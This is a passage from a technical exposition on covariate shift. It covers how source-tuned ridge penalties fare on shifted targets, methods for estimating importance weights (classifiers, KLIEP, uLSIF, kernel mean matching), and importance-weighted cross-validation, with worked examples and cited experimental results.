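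In the two-kinds example, $\sigma^2/n = 0.02$, the source averages are $s = (1, 0.1)$, and the target averages are the same values in reverse order. The table gives the best penalties for three choices of the coefficients.

| Coefficients $\beta$ | Source's best $\lambda$ | Target's best $\lambda$ | Target excess at source's best | Target excess at target's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1), shift to weak signal | 0.069 | 0.389 | 0.074 | 0.024 |
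| (0.1, 1), shift to strong signal | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| (1, 1), equal signal | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.169 | 0.169 |

In the original example, the separate penalties are 0.02 for the strong direction and 2 for the weak one. Source tuning gives a penalty less than a fifth of the best one for the target, and triples the excess error. With the coefficients exchanged, the distributions differ by just as much, but source tuning adds almost no excess error. The tuned penalty is a harmonic mean of the separate penalties, which lies close to the smallest of them, so the strong direction largely determines it even when that direction is rare in the source.

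If the model is correct, the harm also shrinks toward zero with more data. With 11,000 points instead of 110, each $\lambda_j$ is a hundred times smaller, and the harm from tuning on the source falls from 0.050 to about 0.0002.

When the signal is equally strong in every direction, all the $\lambda_j$ are equal and one penalty is best for every target. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) prove this in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* without requiring orthogonal inputs. They assume that the coefficients are random, with the same expected square $\alpha^2/p$ in each direction. The best penalty for any target input distribution is then $(p/n)\,\sigma^2/\alpha^2$, the same expression as $\lambda_j$. They note that ordinary tuning on the source is enough in this case, but that equal signals are generally unrealistic.

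Tuning on the source can also be safe when the signals are unequal. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, consider inputs that lie in one subspace in the source and another in the target, with equal variance in every direction of each subspace. With unlimited source data, the target risk is an increasing linear function of the source risk as the ridge penalty varies, if one subspace contains the other or if the true coefficient vector lies in the source subspace.

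The equal-variance assumption rules out the two-kinds example, in which the source covers one of the two directions only thinly. In practice, LeJeune and colleagues did find a roughly linear relation between object detectors' errors on COCO 2017, the image collection they were trained on, and their errors on another collection, VOC 2012. Every detector did worse on VOC 2012.

### The best penalty for larger models

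In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) compare a ridge penalty tuned on the training distribution with one tuned on the shifted test distribution. Their model is a neural network with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and fixed, and an output layer fitted by ridge regression. They calculate its error in the limit where the numbers of input dimensions, observations and hidden units grow in proportion, assuming that the true relation is linear with equal expected signal in every direction. They call a shift hard if the test distribution has relatively more variance in directions where the training distribution has little.

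When the shift was hard and the network had fewer hidden units than observations, the best penalty for the target was much larger than the best penalty for the source. For networks with many more units than observations, the two penalties were nearly equal, and in the limit of infinite width the best penalty provably does not depend on the shift. The gap in small networks probably arises because a narrow random layer cannot represent the true relation exactly, so the model is misspecified.

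The choice of tuning data also changed how target error depended on network size. Adding hidden units never increased the target error when the penalty was tuned on the target, but when it was tuned on the source and the shift was hard enough, the error rose and then fell again as the network grew.

A shift can greatly change the error without changing the best penalty. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derives a formula for the average target error of kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between inputs. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, but the results agree closely with the paper's experiments. The formula represents the shift with an overlap matrix, which describes how the target distribution weights the components of the kernel.

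A shift in the inputs can lower the test error as well as raise it. Canatar and colleagues adjusted the probability of each test image in a set of 1,000 handwritten eights and nines, and found some test distributions that were easier than the training distribution and others that were harder.

They also solve a linear case in which the source inputs vary equally in $M$ of $D$ directions and not at all in the rest, while the target inputs vary equally in all $D$. If the $M$ directions contain the whole signal, the best penalty in their parametrisation is $M/D$ times the noise variance, which does not depend on the target distribution. The shift multiplies the importance of every direction the model can learn by the same factor, so it does not change the best trade-off between them.

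Worst-case theory points towards a smaller penalty. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, study kernel ridge regression without importance weights in fitting. They assume that the true function belongs to the kernel's family of functions and that no importance weight exceeds a bound $B$. Up to constants and with the size of the true function set to 1, their bound on the target error is

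$$\lambda B + \sigma^2 B\,\frac{\log n}{n}\sum_{j}\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j + \lambda B},$$

where the $\mu_j$ are the kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how easily it fits each component of a function. The first term is squared bias and the second is variance.

When the eigenvalues fall as $1/j^2$, the penalty that minimises the bound is proportional to $B^{-1/3}$, so a shift with $B = 8$ halves that penalty. If an analyst keeps the penalty suited to no shift, the bias term grows in proportion to $B$, while the error under the best penalty grows only as $B^{2/3}$. For linear or polynomial regression with a fixed number of terms, the recommended penalty does not depend on $B$.

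In the ridge example, the shift required more shrinkage because the signal was weak where the source had few observations. Ma and colleagues reach a different result because they protect against every function of a given size, including those with a strong signal in that region. An analyst who knows only that the weights are large therefore doesn't know whether to raise or lower a source-tuned penalty.

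### When the best penalty is negative

With orthogonal inputs and a positive signal in every direction, the best penalty lies between the smallest and largest $\lambda_j$, so it is positive. Patil and colleagues prove more generally that under covariate shift the best penalty is never negative if there are more observations than coefficients. They work in the limit where both grow in proportion.

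When a model has more coefficients than observations, the best ridge penalty $\lambda$ for the target distribution can be negative. Many coefficient vectors then fit the training data exactly, and ridge regression with a vanishing penalty picks the smallest of them, which shrinks the estimates even at $\lambda = 0$. If the target distribution favours directions with a strong signal, less shrinkage would be better. A negative penalty removes some of the shrinkage but increases variance.

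When the source inputs have equal variance in every direction and there is no noise, the best penalty is negative if the product of target variance and squared coefficient, averaged over directions, exceeds the product of their separate averages. Noise makes this condition harder to meet. Without a shift, the best penalty for such inputs is never negative, so the shift alone makes it negative here.

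Patil and colleagues also trained ridge regression to predict the value of handwritten digits, then removed some digits from the test set. The best penalty was 1.03 with all the digits present, 0 without threes and fours, and −0.48 without twos, threes and fours. Removing digits selects test examples by their output, so this is covariate shift only to the extent that an image determines its digit. Most software searches only positive penalties, so it would miss a negative optimum even with a good selection criterion.

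The best penalty can be negative even without a shift. In the infinitely wide networks that Tripuraneni and colleagues study, the nonlinear layer itself acts as a penalty, and the best explicit penalty is negative whenever the noise variance is smaller than this built-in penalty. The same explicit penalty is best with or without a shift.

### Does a flexible enough model make weighting unnecessary?

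Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to make most problems approximately well specified, and that maximum likelihood on source data is then enough without importance weighting. When the model is misspecified, they find that weighted likelihood works better in some cases, if the weights are bounded.

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, point out that flexible models can be misspecified too. For example, a family of smooth functions does not contain a function with a jump, however many parameters it has. They prove that kernel ridge regression without weights converges to the best approximation of the true function under the source distribution, while the weighted version converges to the best approximation under the target. The two approximations are the same if the family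 contains the true function. They add that more flexible models come closer to this case, so the objection is partly right about fitting.

The case for ignoring the shift when the family contains the true function is much weaker for selection. A flexible model has to be restrained by a penalty, a kernel width or a number of training steps, and the best amount of restraint can still depend on the shift. Ma and colleagues study least squares restricted to the smallest ball of functions that contains the truth. Without a shift, this method is as good as ridge regression. With weights as large as about $n^{2/3}$, its worst-case error stays above a fixed constant as the sample grows, while the error of ridge regression with a suitable penalty falls as $n^{-2/9}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. In their simulations, the norm of the good estimates grew far beyond that of the true function as the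 shift became more severe.

Their method fits without weights, but its penalty depends on the bound $B$, and ordinary cross-validation on the source provides no information about $B$. Steingrimsson and colleagues note that, for any model, source cross-validation gives a biased estimate of target performance if prediction error modifiers are distributed differently in the two populations, so tuning by it is likely to lead to a suboptimal choice. Weighting the held-out losses corrects this bias, even if the model is misspecified, provided the weights are accurate and the conditions of the importance-weighting identity hold.

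## Checking the shift and estimating the importance weights

Weighted validation needs an importance weight for every labelled source observation, and analysts usually have to estimate these weights. They first check for missing overlap between source and target inputs and for a change in the relation between input and output, because weights cannot correct for either.

### Collecting target inputs and testing for a difference

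The first step is to collect unlabelled inputs from the conditions in which people will use the model, and record them the same way as the source inputs. Experiments on weight estimation typically use 500 to a few thousand target inputs, often with only about 100 labelled source observations. Holding some target inputs out of the estimation makes checks on the finished weights more informative.

Comparing the inputs one column at a time can miss covariate shift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) defines covariate shift on the joint distribution, which can change even if the distribution of each input stays the same. Suppose two inputs each follow a standard normal distribution in both source and target, but their correlation is 0.5 in the source and −0.5 in the target. A histogram of either input looks the same in both samples,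 but the importance weight is $\exp(-\tfrac{4}{3}x_1x_2)$, which is 0.26 at the point $(1, 1)$ and 3.8 at $(1, -1)$.

A classifier can detect such differences. The analyst labels every source input 0 and every target input 1, trains a classifier on part of the pooled data, and measures its accuracy on the rest. With equal numbers from each sample, accuracy will be about 50% if the two distributions are the same, so accuracy clearly above 50% is evidence of a shift. In the correlation example, the best possible classifier is right two thirds of the time, but a logistic regression on the two inputs without their product stays near 50% because it responds only to differences in averages. A negative result therefore rules out only the kinds of difference that the classifier can represent.

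Whether a classifier can detect the shift also depends on the sample size. If smoking were the only input in the birth data, the best classifier would guess 2016 for smokers and 2024 for everyone else, and would be right 52.4% of the time. That accuracy reaches two standard errors above chance only with about 1,700 held-out records.

An easily detected shift may still be harmless for a particular model, since shift bias also depends on how the losses vary. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) describes tests for harmful shifts. In one of them, Detectron, the analyst trains more classifiers to agree with the original one on the training data but disagree with it on the target sample. If they can easily disagree, the training data do not determine what the model should predict for those inputs.

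### Target regions without source data

The analyst can next look for target inputs that have no source inputs near them. Hines and Miles (2025), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, point out that overlap can hold in the population and still fail in the sample, with many target observations in a region that contains few or no source observations. To find such regions, the analyst can list the inputs that the classifier rates most likely to belong to the target and check whether any source inputs lie close to them. With equal sample sizes, a probability of 0.99 of belonging to the target corresponds to a weight of 99.

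Poor overlap is more common with many inputs, because small shifts add up. If one normally distributed input shifts by half a standard deviation, the best classifier for telling training inputs from test inputs is right 60% of the time. If twenty independent inputs each shift by that much, it is right 87% of the time.

An input can separate the training and test samples yet have little to do with the output. *Model Monitoring* gives the example of a model trained on coughs recorded in hospitals and then offered to the public as a phone app. If the microphone alone is enough to tell which sample a recording came from, overlap fails for the raw recordings, however similar the coughs are. The analyst can remove such information from the inputs or compute the weights from features a network has learned, but the output must then have the same distribution in both samples given the information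 that remains.

If a real gap remains, no weighting method will fill it. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) selects which target inputs to keep, subject to a minimum fraction, and estimates weights only for those. Its results therefore apply only to that part of the target.

### What unlabelled data cannot test

No amount of unlabelled target data can show whether the distribution of the output given the input has stayed the same, because it contains no outputs. Zhang and colleagues note that the target prediction problem is generally not identifiable if the training and target distributions may differ arbitrarily, so different answers fit the available data equally well.

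Suppose 10% of the patients at one clinic have a disease, and 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of the others have a fever. Then 26% of all patients have a fever, and 31% of those with a fever have the disease. At a second clinic, 38% of patients have a fever. Under covariate shift, 31% of the feverish patients there still have the disease. Under label shift, 30% of all patients there must have the disease, as do 63% of those with a fever. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, and so is the importance weight for fever, 0.38/0.26 or about 1.46. The weights would therefore pass every check on the inputs, but the weighted losses estimate target risk correctly only under covariate shift.

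The analyst has to decide between covariate shift and label shift from knowledge of how the data arise. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) gives the usual causal reading, in which covariate shift goes with inputs that cause the output and label shift with an output that causes the inputs. Predicting birth weight from smoking and the length of the pregnancy fits the first pattern, since both affect birth weight. Predicting a disease from its symptoms fits the second, since the disease causes the symptoms.

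Some cases are harder to classify. *Search for dark matter subhalos among unassociated Fermi-LAT sources* (2025) trains on gamma-ray sources that astronomers have matched to known objects and applies the result to unmatched ones. The inputs differ between the two groups, and in principle either kind of shift could explain the difference. If both the inputs and the relation have changed, Choi (2026) notes in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* that no generic quantity stays fixed, so a correction needs further assumptions about how they changed.

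### Weights from a selection rule, two densities or a classifier

The easiest case is a known selection rule. Suppose the target is a whole population and the source is a sample from it, in which a person with input $x$ is included ($s = 1$) with a known probability. By Bayes' rule,

$$w(x) = \frac{P(s=1)}{P(s=1 \mid x)}.$$

The analyst needs only the inclusion probabilities, since multiplying every weight by a constant does not change how a weighted score ranks the candidates. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) creates shifts this way in benchmark data. An observation enters the training set with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$, where $v$ is four times the standardised value of a random combination of the inputs. That probability is 0.018 for an observation one standard deviation below average on the combination and 0.982 for one that far above average.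 To represent the whole pool, the first would need 55 times the weight of the second. The method fails if some inputs had no chance of selection, or if selection also depended on the output in a way the inputs do not explain.

Without a known rule, the most obvious approach is to estimate both densities and divide. Kernel density estimation places a small bump of width $h$ on each observation and averages the bumps,

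$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x - x_i),$$

once for the source and once for the target. This works with one or two inputs and plenty of data. With many inputs the observations are far apart, and both estimates become poor. An error in the source density also does most damage where that density is small. If the true value is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.005, the weight doubles.

A classifier avoids estimating either density. Train it on $n_S$ source inputs and $n_T$ target inputs, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability it assigns to the target. Bayes' rule gives

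$$\hat w(x) = \frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)}.$$

The first factor corrects for unequal sample sizes. With 100 births from 2016 and 1,000 from 2024, the samples would contain about 7.2 and 24 smokers, so the odds that a smoker comes from 2024 are 3.3 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 100/1,000 gives the correct weight of one third.

The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, because changing $\eta$ from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the weight without changing the predicted class. The classifier must also be flexible enough to represent the true weight. In the toy problem from earlier, with source inputs centred at 1 and target inputs centred at 2, the logarithm of the true weight is $\log 2 - 6x^2 + 28x - 30$, which peaks near $x = 2.33$. Logistic regression on $x$ alone gives a weight that keeps increasing with $x$, while adding $x^2$ as a feature lets the model match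 the true weight exactly.

A classifier can also be too flexible. If it overfits, it assigns the source observations it was trained on a target probability near 0, and so a weight near 0. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) therefore computes the weights for each fold with a classifier trained on the other folds. There is little theory behind the classifier approach. According to *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), nobody had proved a guarantee that covers every step from the classifier to the final weighted average. The paper proves one for logistic regression under specific model assumptions.

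### Matching averages and fitting the ratio directly

Kernel mean matching chooses the weights of the source observations so that weighted source averages agree with target averages for a large family of functions at once. Let $\varphi(x)$ list the values of all those functions at $x$, let $z_j$ be the target inputs, and let $\bar\varphi_T$ be the average of $\varphi(z_j)$ over them. The method minimises

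$$\Big\| \bar\varphi_T - \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_i w_i\,\varphi(x_i) \Big\|^2$$

subject to $0 \le w_i \le B$ and an average weight within a small tolerance of 1. A kernel makes the calculation possible without writing out $\varphi$. The bound $B$ prevents extreme weights, which Laghuvarapu and colleagues regard as the method's main advantage over classifiers when overlap is poor. But the user has to choose the kernel, its width and the bound, and the method produces weights only at the source observations it was given, with no formula for a new input.

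The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, does produce a formula. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, write the weight as a sum of non-negative bumps,

$$\hat w(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{b}\alpha_\ell K_\sigma(x, c_\ell), \qquad \alpha_\ell \ge 0,$$

with up to 100 centres $c_\ell$ drawn from the target inputs, because the weight tends to be large where target inputs are common. Multiplying $\hat w(x)$ by the source density gives an implied target density. KLIEP chooses the coefficients that bring it as close as possible to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The unknown densities drop out, which leaves the problem

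$$\text{maximise}\;\; \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j}\log \hat w(z_j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_i \hat w(x_i) = 1.$$

Without the constraint, the objective would grow without limit as the weights grew. The problem is convex, so any local maximum is global.

Least-squares fitting uses the average squared error of the weights instead. Because $\mathbb{E}_S[w\hat w] = \mathbb{E}_T[\hat w]$ by the importance-weighting identity,

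$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat w - w)^2\big] = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}_S[\hat w^2] - \mathbb{E}_T[\hat w] + \text{a constant},$$

and ordinary sample averages can estimate both terms that depend on $\hat w$. The unconstrained version, called uLSIF, has a closed-form solution, after which the software sets negative coefficients to zero.

Hines and Miles show that KLIEP's objective, the least-squares objective and the usual training loss of a classifier belong to one family, and differ in how much they penalise an error at each size of weight. Least squares penalises an error at a weight of 30 as much as the same error at a weight of 1. KLIEP's objective penalises it a thirtieth as much, and the classifier loss less than a four-hundredth as much. In their simulations, least squares generally did worse than the others when the true weights varied widely, perhaps because it overfits the largest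 weights. They recommend the classifier loss, or the related Itakura–Saito loss, when that is a concern.

Methods that add up bumps or other basis functions scale badly with the number of inputs. Wang and colleagues explain that reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $(1/\epsilon)^{d/s}$ basis functions, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $s$ measures the smoothness of the true ratio. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $s = 2$, this means about 10 basis functions with two inputs and 100,000 with ten. Each function adds a coefficient to estimate, so the variance also rises.

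| Method | What it needs | Weights at new inputs? | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known selection rule | Inclusion probabilities | Yes | Selection depends on the output |
| Two density estimates | Two kernel widths | Yes | Many inputs; small source density |
| Classifier | Accurate probabilities | Yes | Overfitting; poor calibration |
| Kernel mean matching | Kernel width, bound $B$ | No | No direct way to tune it |
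| KLIEP | Kernel width | Yes | Many inputs |
| Least squares (uLSIF) | Kernel width, a penalty | Yes | Many inputs; very large weights |

Newer methods deal with source and target distributions that are far apart. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) lists "telescoping" estimators, which insert intermediate distributions between source and target and multiply the ratios of neighbouring ones. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) builds on the relative ratio, which divides the target density by a mixture of both densities instead of by the source density. If the target makes up a tenth of the mixture, this ratio cannot exceed 10. Neither approach provides source losses where there are no source observations, so both help the ratio estimate more than the selection score.

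### Why weighted validation cannot tune the weights

Most of these methods have a setting such as a kernel width. Choosing the value that gives the lowest weighted validation error is circular, because changing the setting also changes the weights used to compute that error. Weighted validation compares candidate models under one fixed set of weights.

In the birth-weight example, candidate A has a loss of 0.300 on smokers' babies and 0.252 on the others, and its true target risk is 0.2532. A faulty estimator that gave every smoker a weight of zero would score A at 0.252. It would look better than the correct weights because it ignores the cases that A predicts worst. Ordinary validation does not solve this, since it estimates source risk. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, conclude that the analyst has to tune the weight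 estimator separately, using inputs alone, and fix the weights before using them to choose a model.

KLIEP has its own cross-validation for this purpose. The analyst splits the target inputs into, say, five parts. For each kernel width, KLIEP estimates the weights from four parts and all the source inputs, and the score is the average of $\log\hat w(z)$ over the fifth part. After repeating this for each part, the analyst keeps the width with the highest average score and refits on all the target inputs. (The text of both KLIEP papers mistakenly speaks of minimising this score, but the pseudo-code for the first takes the maximum.)

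This score uses no outputs and no predictive model, so it avoids the circularity. The estimator that gave smokers no weight would score minus infinity if even one smoker appeared among the held-out target inputs. Uniform weights score zero, so a positive score suggests that the estimated weights bring the source closer to the target than no weighting does. Splitting the target inputs does little harm because they are usually plentiful, and the scarce labelled observations do not need to be split. Kernel mean matching cannot use this procedure because it gives no weights at held-out inputs. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025), which reweights records from private agencies for Japanese labour statistics, also notes this difference between the two methods. Least-squares fitting can use a similar procedure that computes its own objective on held-out source and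 target inputs.

The procedure finds the best of the candidate widths, but even that width may be poor. The 2008 paper proves that KLIEP's error falls at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or slightly more slowly if the number of kernels grows. The proof assumes that the true weights lie between two positive bounds wherever there are data.

### How the estimators compare

The original KLIEP experiments first tested the accuracy of the estimated weights. The source inputs were 100 draws from a standard normal distribution in up to 20 dimensions, and the target inputs were 1,000 draws from the same distribution with its mean shifted by 1 in one dimension. The error of the two-density method rose sharply with dimension. KLIEP with cross-validation had significantly smaller errors than logistic regression with its kernel width chosen by cross-validation.

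Sugiyama and colleagues then used the weights for prediction on nine benchmark data sets with 7 to 21 inputs, each with 100 labelled source observations and 500 target observations. They fitted a kernel model by weighted least squares and chose its penalty and kernel width by importance-weighted cross-validation. They scaled the errors so that the average target error without weights was 1.00. The average error was 0.94 with KLIEP, 1.06 with logistic regression and 1.07 with separate density estimation. With kernel mean matching it was 1.00, 0.98 or 1.20, depending on the kernel width. KLIEP's error was below 1 on all nine data sets, while that of separate density estimation was above 1 on seven. KLIEP's 6% gain is modest compared with the standard deviation of about 0.35 between runs, and badly estimated weights gave higher errors than no weights.

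Recent comparisons, which use larger samples, favour classifiers and tree methods over the kernel estimators. *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) measures the mean squared error of the logarithm of the ratio. With 20 inputs, 5,000 observations from each distribution and a simple shift in the mean, the error was 0.049 for the paper's own boosting method, 0.061 for a boosted-tree classifier, 0.566 for KLIEP and 0.602 for uLSIF. Ignoring the shift would give an error of about 1.24. With unequal samples of 9,000 and 1,000 observations, the classifier's error rose to 0.139, the largest proportional increase of any method, while KLIEP's barely changed. The same proportional error adds equally to this measure whether the weight is small or large, so the measure probably overstates how much worse the kernel methods would be for scoring models.

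Wang and colleagues reweighted a kernel ridge regression on five data sets and measured its prediction error on the target data, divided by the variance of the output and averaged over 15 runs.

| Data set | Unweighted | Classifier | KLIEP | uLSIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.544 | 0.535 | 0.531 | 0.525 |
| Billboard Spotify | 0.582 | 0.579 | 0.565 | 0.582 |
| Cancer mortality | 0.704 | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.704 |
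| Computer activity | 0.278 | 0.273 | 0.302 | 0.668 |
| Diamond prices | 0.231 | 0.183 | 0.228 | 0.239 |

The classifier was the only method that did better than no weighting in every row, and most of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. On the computer activity data, uLSIF more than doubled the error. Wang and colleagues' method, which builds the ratio from functions that each use one combination of the inputs, had the lowest error on four of the five datasets.

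The choice of weight estimator may matter less when the shift is smooth and there are few inputs. Zhang and colleagues use KLIEP with five-fold cross-validation in their births study. In their simulations, which had two or six inputs, using other estimators or the true weights led to broadly similar conclusions about which selection methods work.

### Checking the finished weights

A simple check on any set of weights is to average them over the source. If the source covers the whole target, the true weights average 1, so the estimates should too. In the two-kinds ridge example, a hundred weights of 0.1 and ten weights of 10 sum to 110, as they should for 110 observations. An average far from 1 suggests a missing sample-size factor, a poorly calibrated classifier or a few extreme weights. KLIEP forces the average to equal 1 on the source inputs it was fitted to, so for KLIEP the check is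 informative only on other source inputs. This constraint can also hide missing overlap, because the true ratio averages 0.8 over the source if the source covers only 80% of the target.

The second check is that weighted source averages should match target averages:

$$\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_i \hat w(x_i)\,g(x_i) \approx \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_j g(z_j).$$

The function $g$ can be each input in turn. For example, weighted 2016 births should include about 2.4% smokers, though a sample of 200 births from 2016 has only about 14 smokers, so even good weights will not match that figure exactly. The check should also include squares and products of the inputs. In the correlation example, weights of 1 for everyone match the averages of both inputs perfectly, but the average product is 0.5 in the source and −0.5 in the target. For choosing between two models, another useful $g$ is the squared difference between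 their predictions, which can be computed without outputs and is largest where the choice matters most.

Choi turns this check into a formal procedure. The analyst fixes the weights and a list of functions, each with a tolerance, and then observes new target inputs one at a time. Confidence intervals for the target averages narrow as data accumulate, and the analyst confirms the weights once every interval lies within tolerance of the corresponding weighted source average. The intervals are valid at all times simultaneously, so if any average is out of tolerance, the probability of ever confirming the weights stays below a chosen level such as 5%. This guarantee covers only the listed functions, and if the weighted source averages are themselves estimates, the tolerances must be tighter to allow for their error.

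## Importance-weighted cross-validation, step by step

Once the weights are fixed, the analyst can score the candidates with importance-weighted cross-validation (IWCV), which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed. IWCV works like ordinary cross-validation, except that it multiplies each held-out loss by the importance weight of its input.

1. Compute the weight of every labelled source observation from the inputs alone. Use the same weights for all candidates.
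2. Split the source observations at random into $k$ folds, often five or ten, and run ordinary cross-validation on every candidate with the same split, keeping each held-out loss.
3. Multiply each held-out loss by the weight of its input, then average within folds and across folds.
4. Take the settings with the lowest average and refit the model with them on all the source data.

Write $F_1, \dots, F_k$ for the folds and $\hat f_{-j}$ for the candidate fitted without fold $j$. Its score is

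$$\mathrm{IWCV} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|F_j|}\sum_{i \in F_j} w(x_i)\,\ell\big(y_i, \hat f_{-j}(x_i)\big).$$

Importance-weighted cross-validation requires the same number of fits as ordinary cross-validation and is identical to it when all weights equal 1. The target inputs affect the score only through the weights.

When a few observations carry most of the weight, a random split can distribute them unevenly across folds. In the two-kinds ridge example, only 10 of the 110 observations are of kind 2, the common kind in the target. With ten random folds of eleven, about a third of the folds contain no kind 2 observations, and holding out a fold that contains three leaves only seven to fit the second coefficient. Dividing each kind evenly among the folds avoids this.

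### Why the score is unbiased

The proof is shortest when each fold is a single observation. Leave out observation $j$ and hold the other $n-1$ fixed. The fitted model $\hat f_{-j}$ is then a fixed function, and the left-out observation is a fresh draw from the source, so the importance-weighting identity applies:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(x_j)\,\ell(y_j, \hat f_{-j}(x_j)) \,\big|\, \text{the other } n-1 \text{ observations}\big] = R_T(\hat f_{-j}).$$

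Averaging over the other observations gives the expected target risk of a model fitted to $n-1$ source observations. This holds for every $j$, so it also holds for the average over all $n$.

The argument does not depend on the loss or the fitting method, so it covers the misclassification rate, which is not a smooth function of the parameters, and models without a fixed number of parameters. Earlier criteria for covariate shift did not apply to classification, and Sugiyama and colleagues present this generality as their method's main advantage. By the same reasoning, the score with larger folds estimates the target risk of a model fitted to fewer observations, for example 135 of 150 with ten folds. Such a model is usually a little worse than the final one, so the score tends to be slightly pessimistic.

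The result has two other limits. First, it applies to the score of one candidate, averaged over training sets. The lowest of several scores is on average too low, because picking the lowest favours candidates whose scores are too low by chance. Second, Sugiyama and colleagues warn that an unbiased score may still select poorly because it varies from sample to sample, and a few large weights make it vary more.

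The proof also assumes known weights. If an analyst estimates them from separate inputs as $\hat w(x)$, the expected score is $\mathbb{E}_S[\hat w(x) L]$. Up to a constant, that is the risk under a target whose density is proportional to $\hat w(x)\,p_S(x)$. Inaccurate weights therefore make the score measure risk under the wrong target, which harms selection only if that target and the true one rank the candidates differently.

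### The ridge example again

In the two-kinds example, the weights are 0.1 for kind 1 and 10 for kind 2. The table gives the expected leave-one-out loss on each kind, including the noise variance of 2.2, and the scores from combining these losses.

| Candidate | Loss, kind 1 | Loss, kind 2 | Ordinary score | Weighted score | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 2.222 | 2.444 | 2.242 | 2.424 | 2.402 |
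| $\lambda = 0.03$ | 2.222 | 2.339 | 2.232 | 2.328 | 2.321 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 2.227 | 2.258 | 2.230 | 2.256 | 2.255 |
| $\lambda = 0.3$ | 2.272 | 2.220 | 2.267 | 2.224 | 2.225 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 2.481 | 2.211 | 2.456 | 2.235 | 2.235 |
| Always predict zero | 3.300 | 2.211 | 3.201 | 2.310 | 2.310 |

Both scores are mixtures of the same two loss columns. The ordinary score puts ten elevenths of the weight on kind 1 and selects $\lambda = 0.1$. The weighted score puts ten elevenths on kind 2, so it follows the target risk closely and selects $\lambda = 0.3$. The small gap between the weighted score and the target risk at $\lambda = 0$ arises because leaving out a kind 2 observation reduces their number from ten to nine.

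In this example, the weights can be quite inaccurate without changing the choice of $\lambda$. The correct weight for kind 2 is 100 times the weight for kind 1, but the expected score still selects $\lambda = 0.3$ for estimated ratios between about 11 and 239. Below that range it selects a smaller penalty, and above that range it selects $\lambda = 1$, which is only slightly worse.

### What the original experiments found

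Sugiyama and colleagues tested IWCV on two artificial problems in which they knew the weights. In both, the candidate models were fitted with the eleven weight exponents from 0 to 1. They used ten folds and 1,000 simulated data sets, and compared three ways of choosing the exponent: ordinary cross-validation, IWCV, and oracle selection, which uses the target outputs to pick the exponent with the lowest target error.

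The toy regression problem has source inputs centred at 1 and target inputs centred at 2. The true function is $\sin(\pi x)/(\pi x)$, which falls from 1 at $x=0$ to 0 at $x=1$, dips below zero, and returns to 0 at $x=2$. The model is a straight line, so it is misspecified. The line fitted without importance weights follows the steep fall through the middle of the 150 training points and keeps falling where the function turns back up.

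The classification problem has two-dimensional inputs and 500 training points. The best boundary between the classes is vertical where the second coordinate is positive and slanted where it is negative. About 98% of source inputs have a positive second coordinate, while about 84% of target inputs have a negative one. The classifier is linear, so it cannot represent both pieces of the boundary.

| Average target error ± standard deviation | Ordinary cross-validation | IWCV | Oracle selection |
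|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, squared error | 0.356 ± 0.086 | 0.077 ± 0.020 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Classification, share wrong | 0.132 ± 0.030 | 0.108 ± 0.026 | 0.090 ± 0.008 |

In the regression problem, IWCV closed 97% of the gap between ordinary cross-validation and the oracle. Noise contributes 0.0625 to every figure in that row, which makes the improvement look smaller than it is. Without the noise, the error is about 0.29 with ordinary cross-validation and about 0.015 with IWCV. In classification, IWCV closed a little over half of the gap. Both improvements over ordinary cross-validation were significant at the 1% level.

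Using estimated densities instead of the true ones made the errors slightly larger but left the pattern the same. This was an easy test, because the regression problem has only one input and one of the two density estimators correctly assumed a normal distribution.

Both problems were built to make the shift matter, with a model too simple for the true relation and a target that lies where the source has little data. The results on real data in the same paper are much more modest. The data are recordings of electrical brain activity from five people, and the task is to tell which of two movements a person intends, so that the signal can control a device. Brain signals drift between sessions, and the paper treats this drift as covariate shift. There are 14 data sets, each with 280 training trials and two to six features. The unlabelled inputs for the weights came from the first half of a later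 session and the test trials from its second half, so these two may also differ slightly. The baseline is unweighted linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier.

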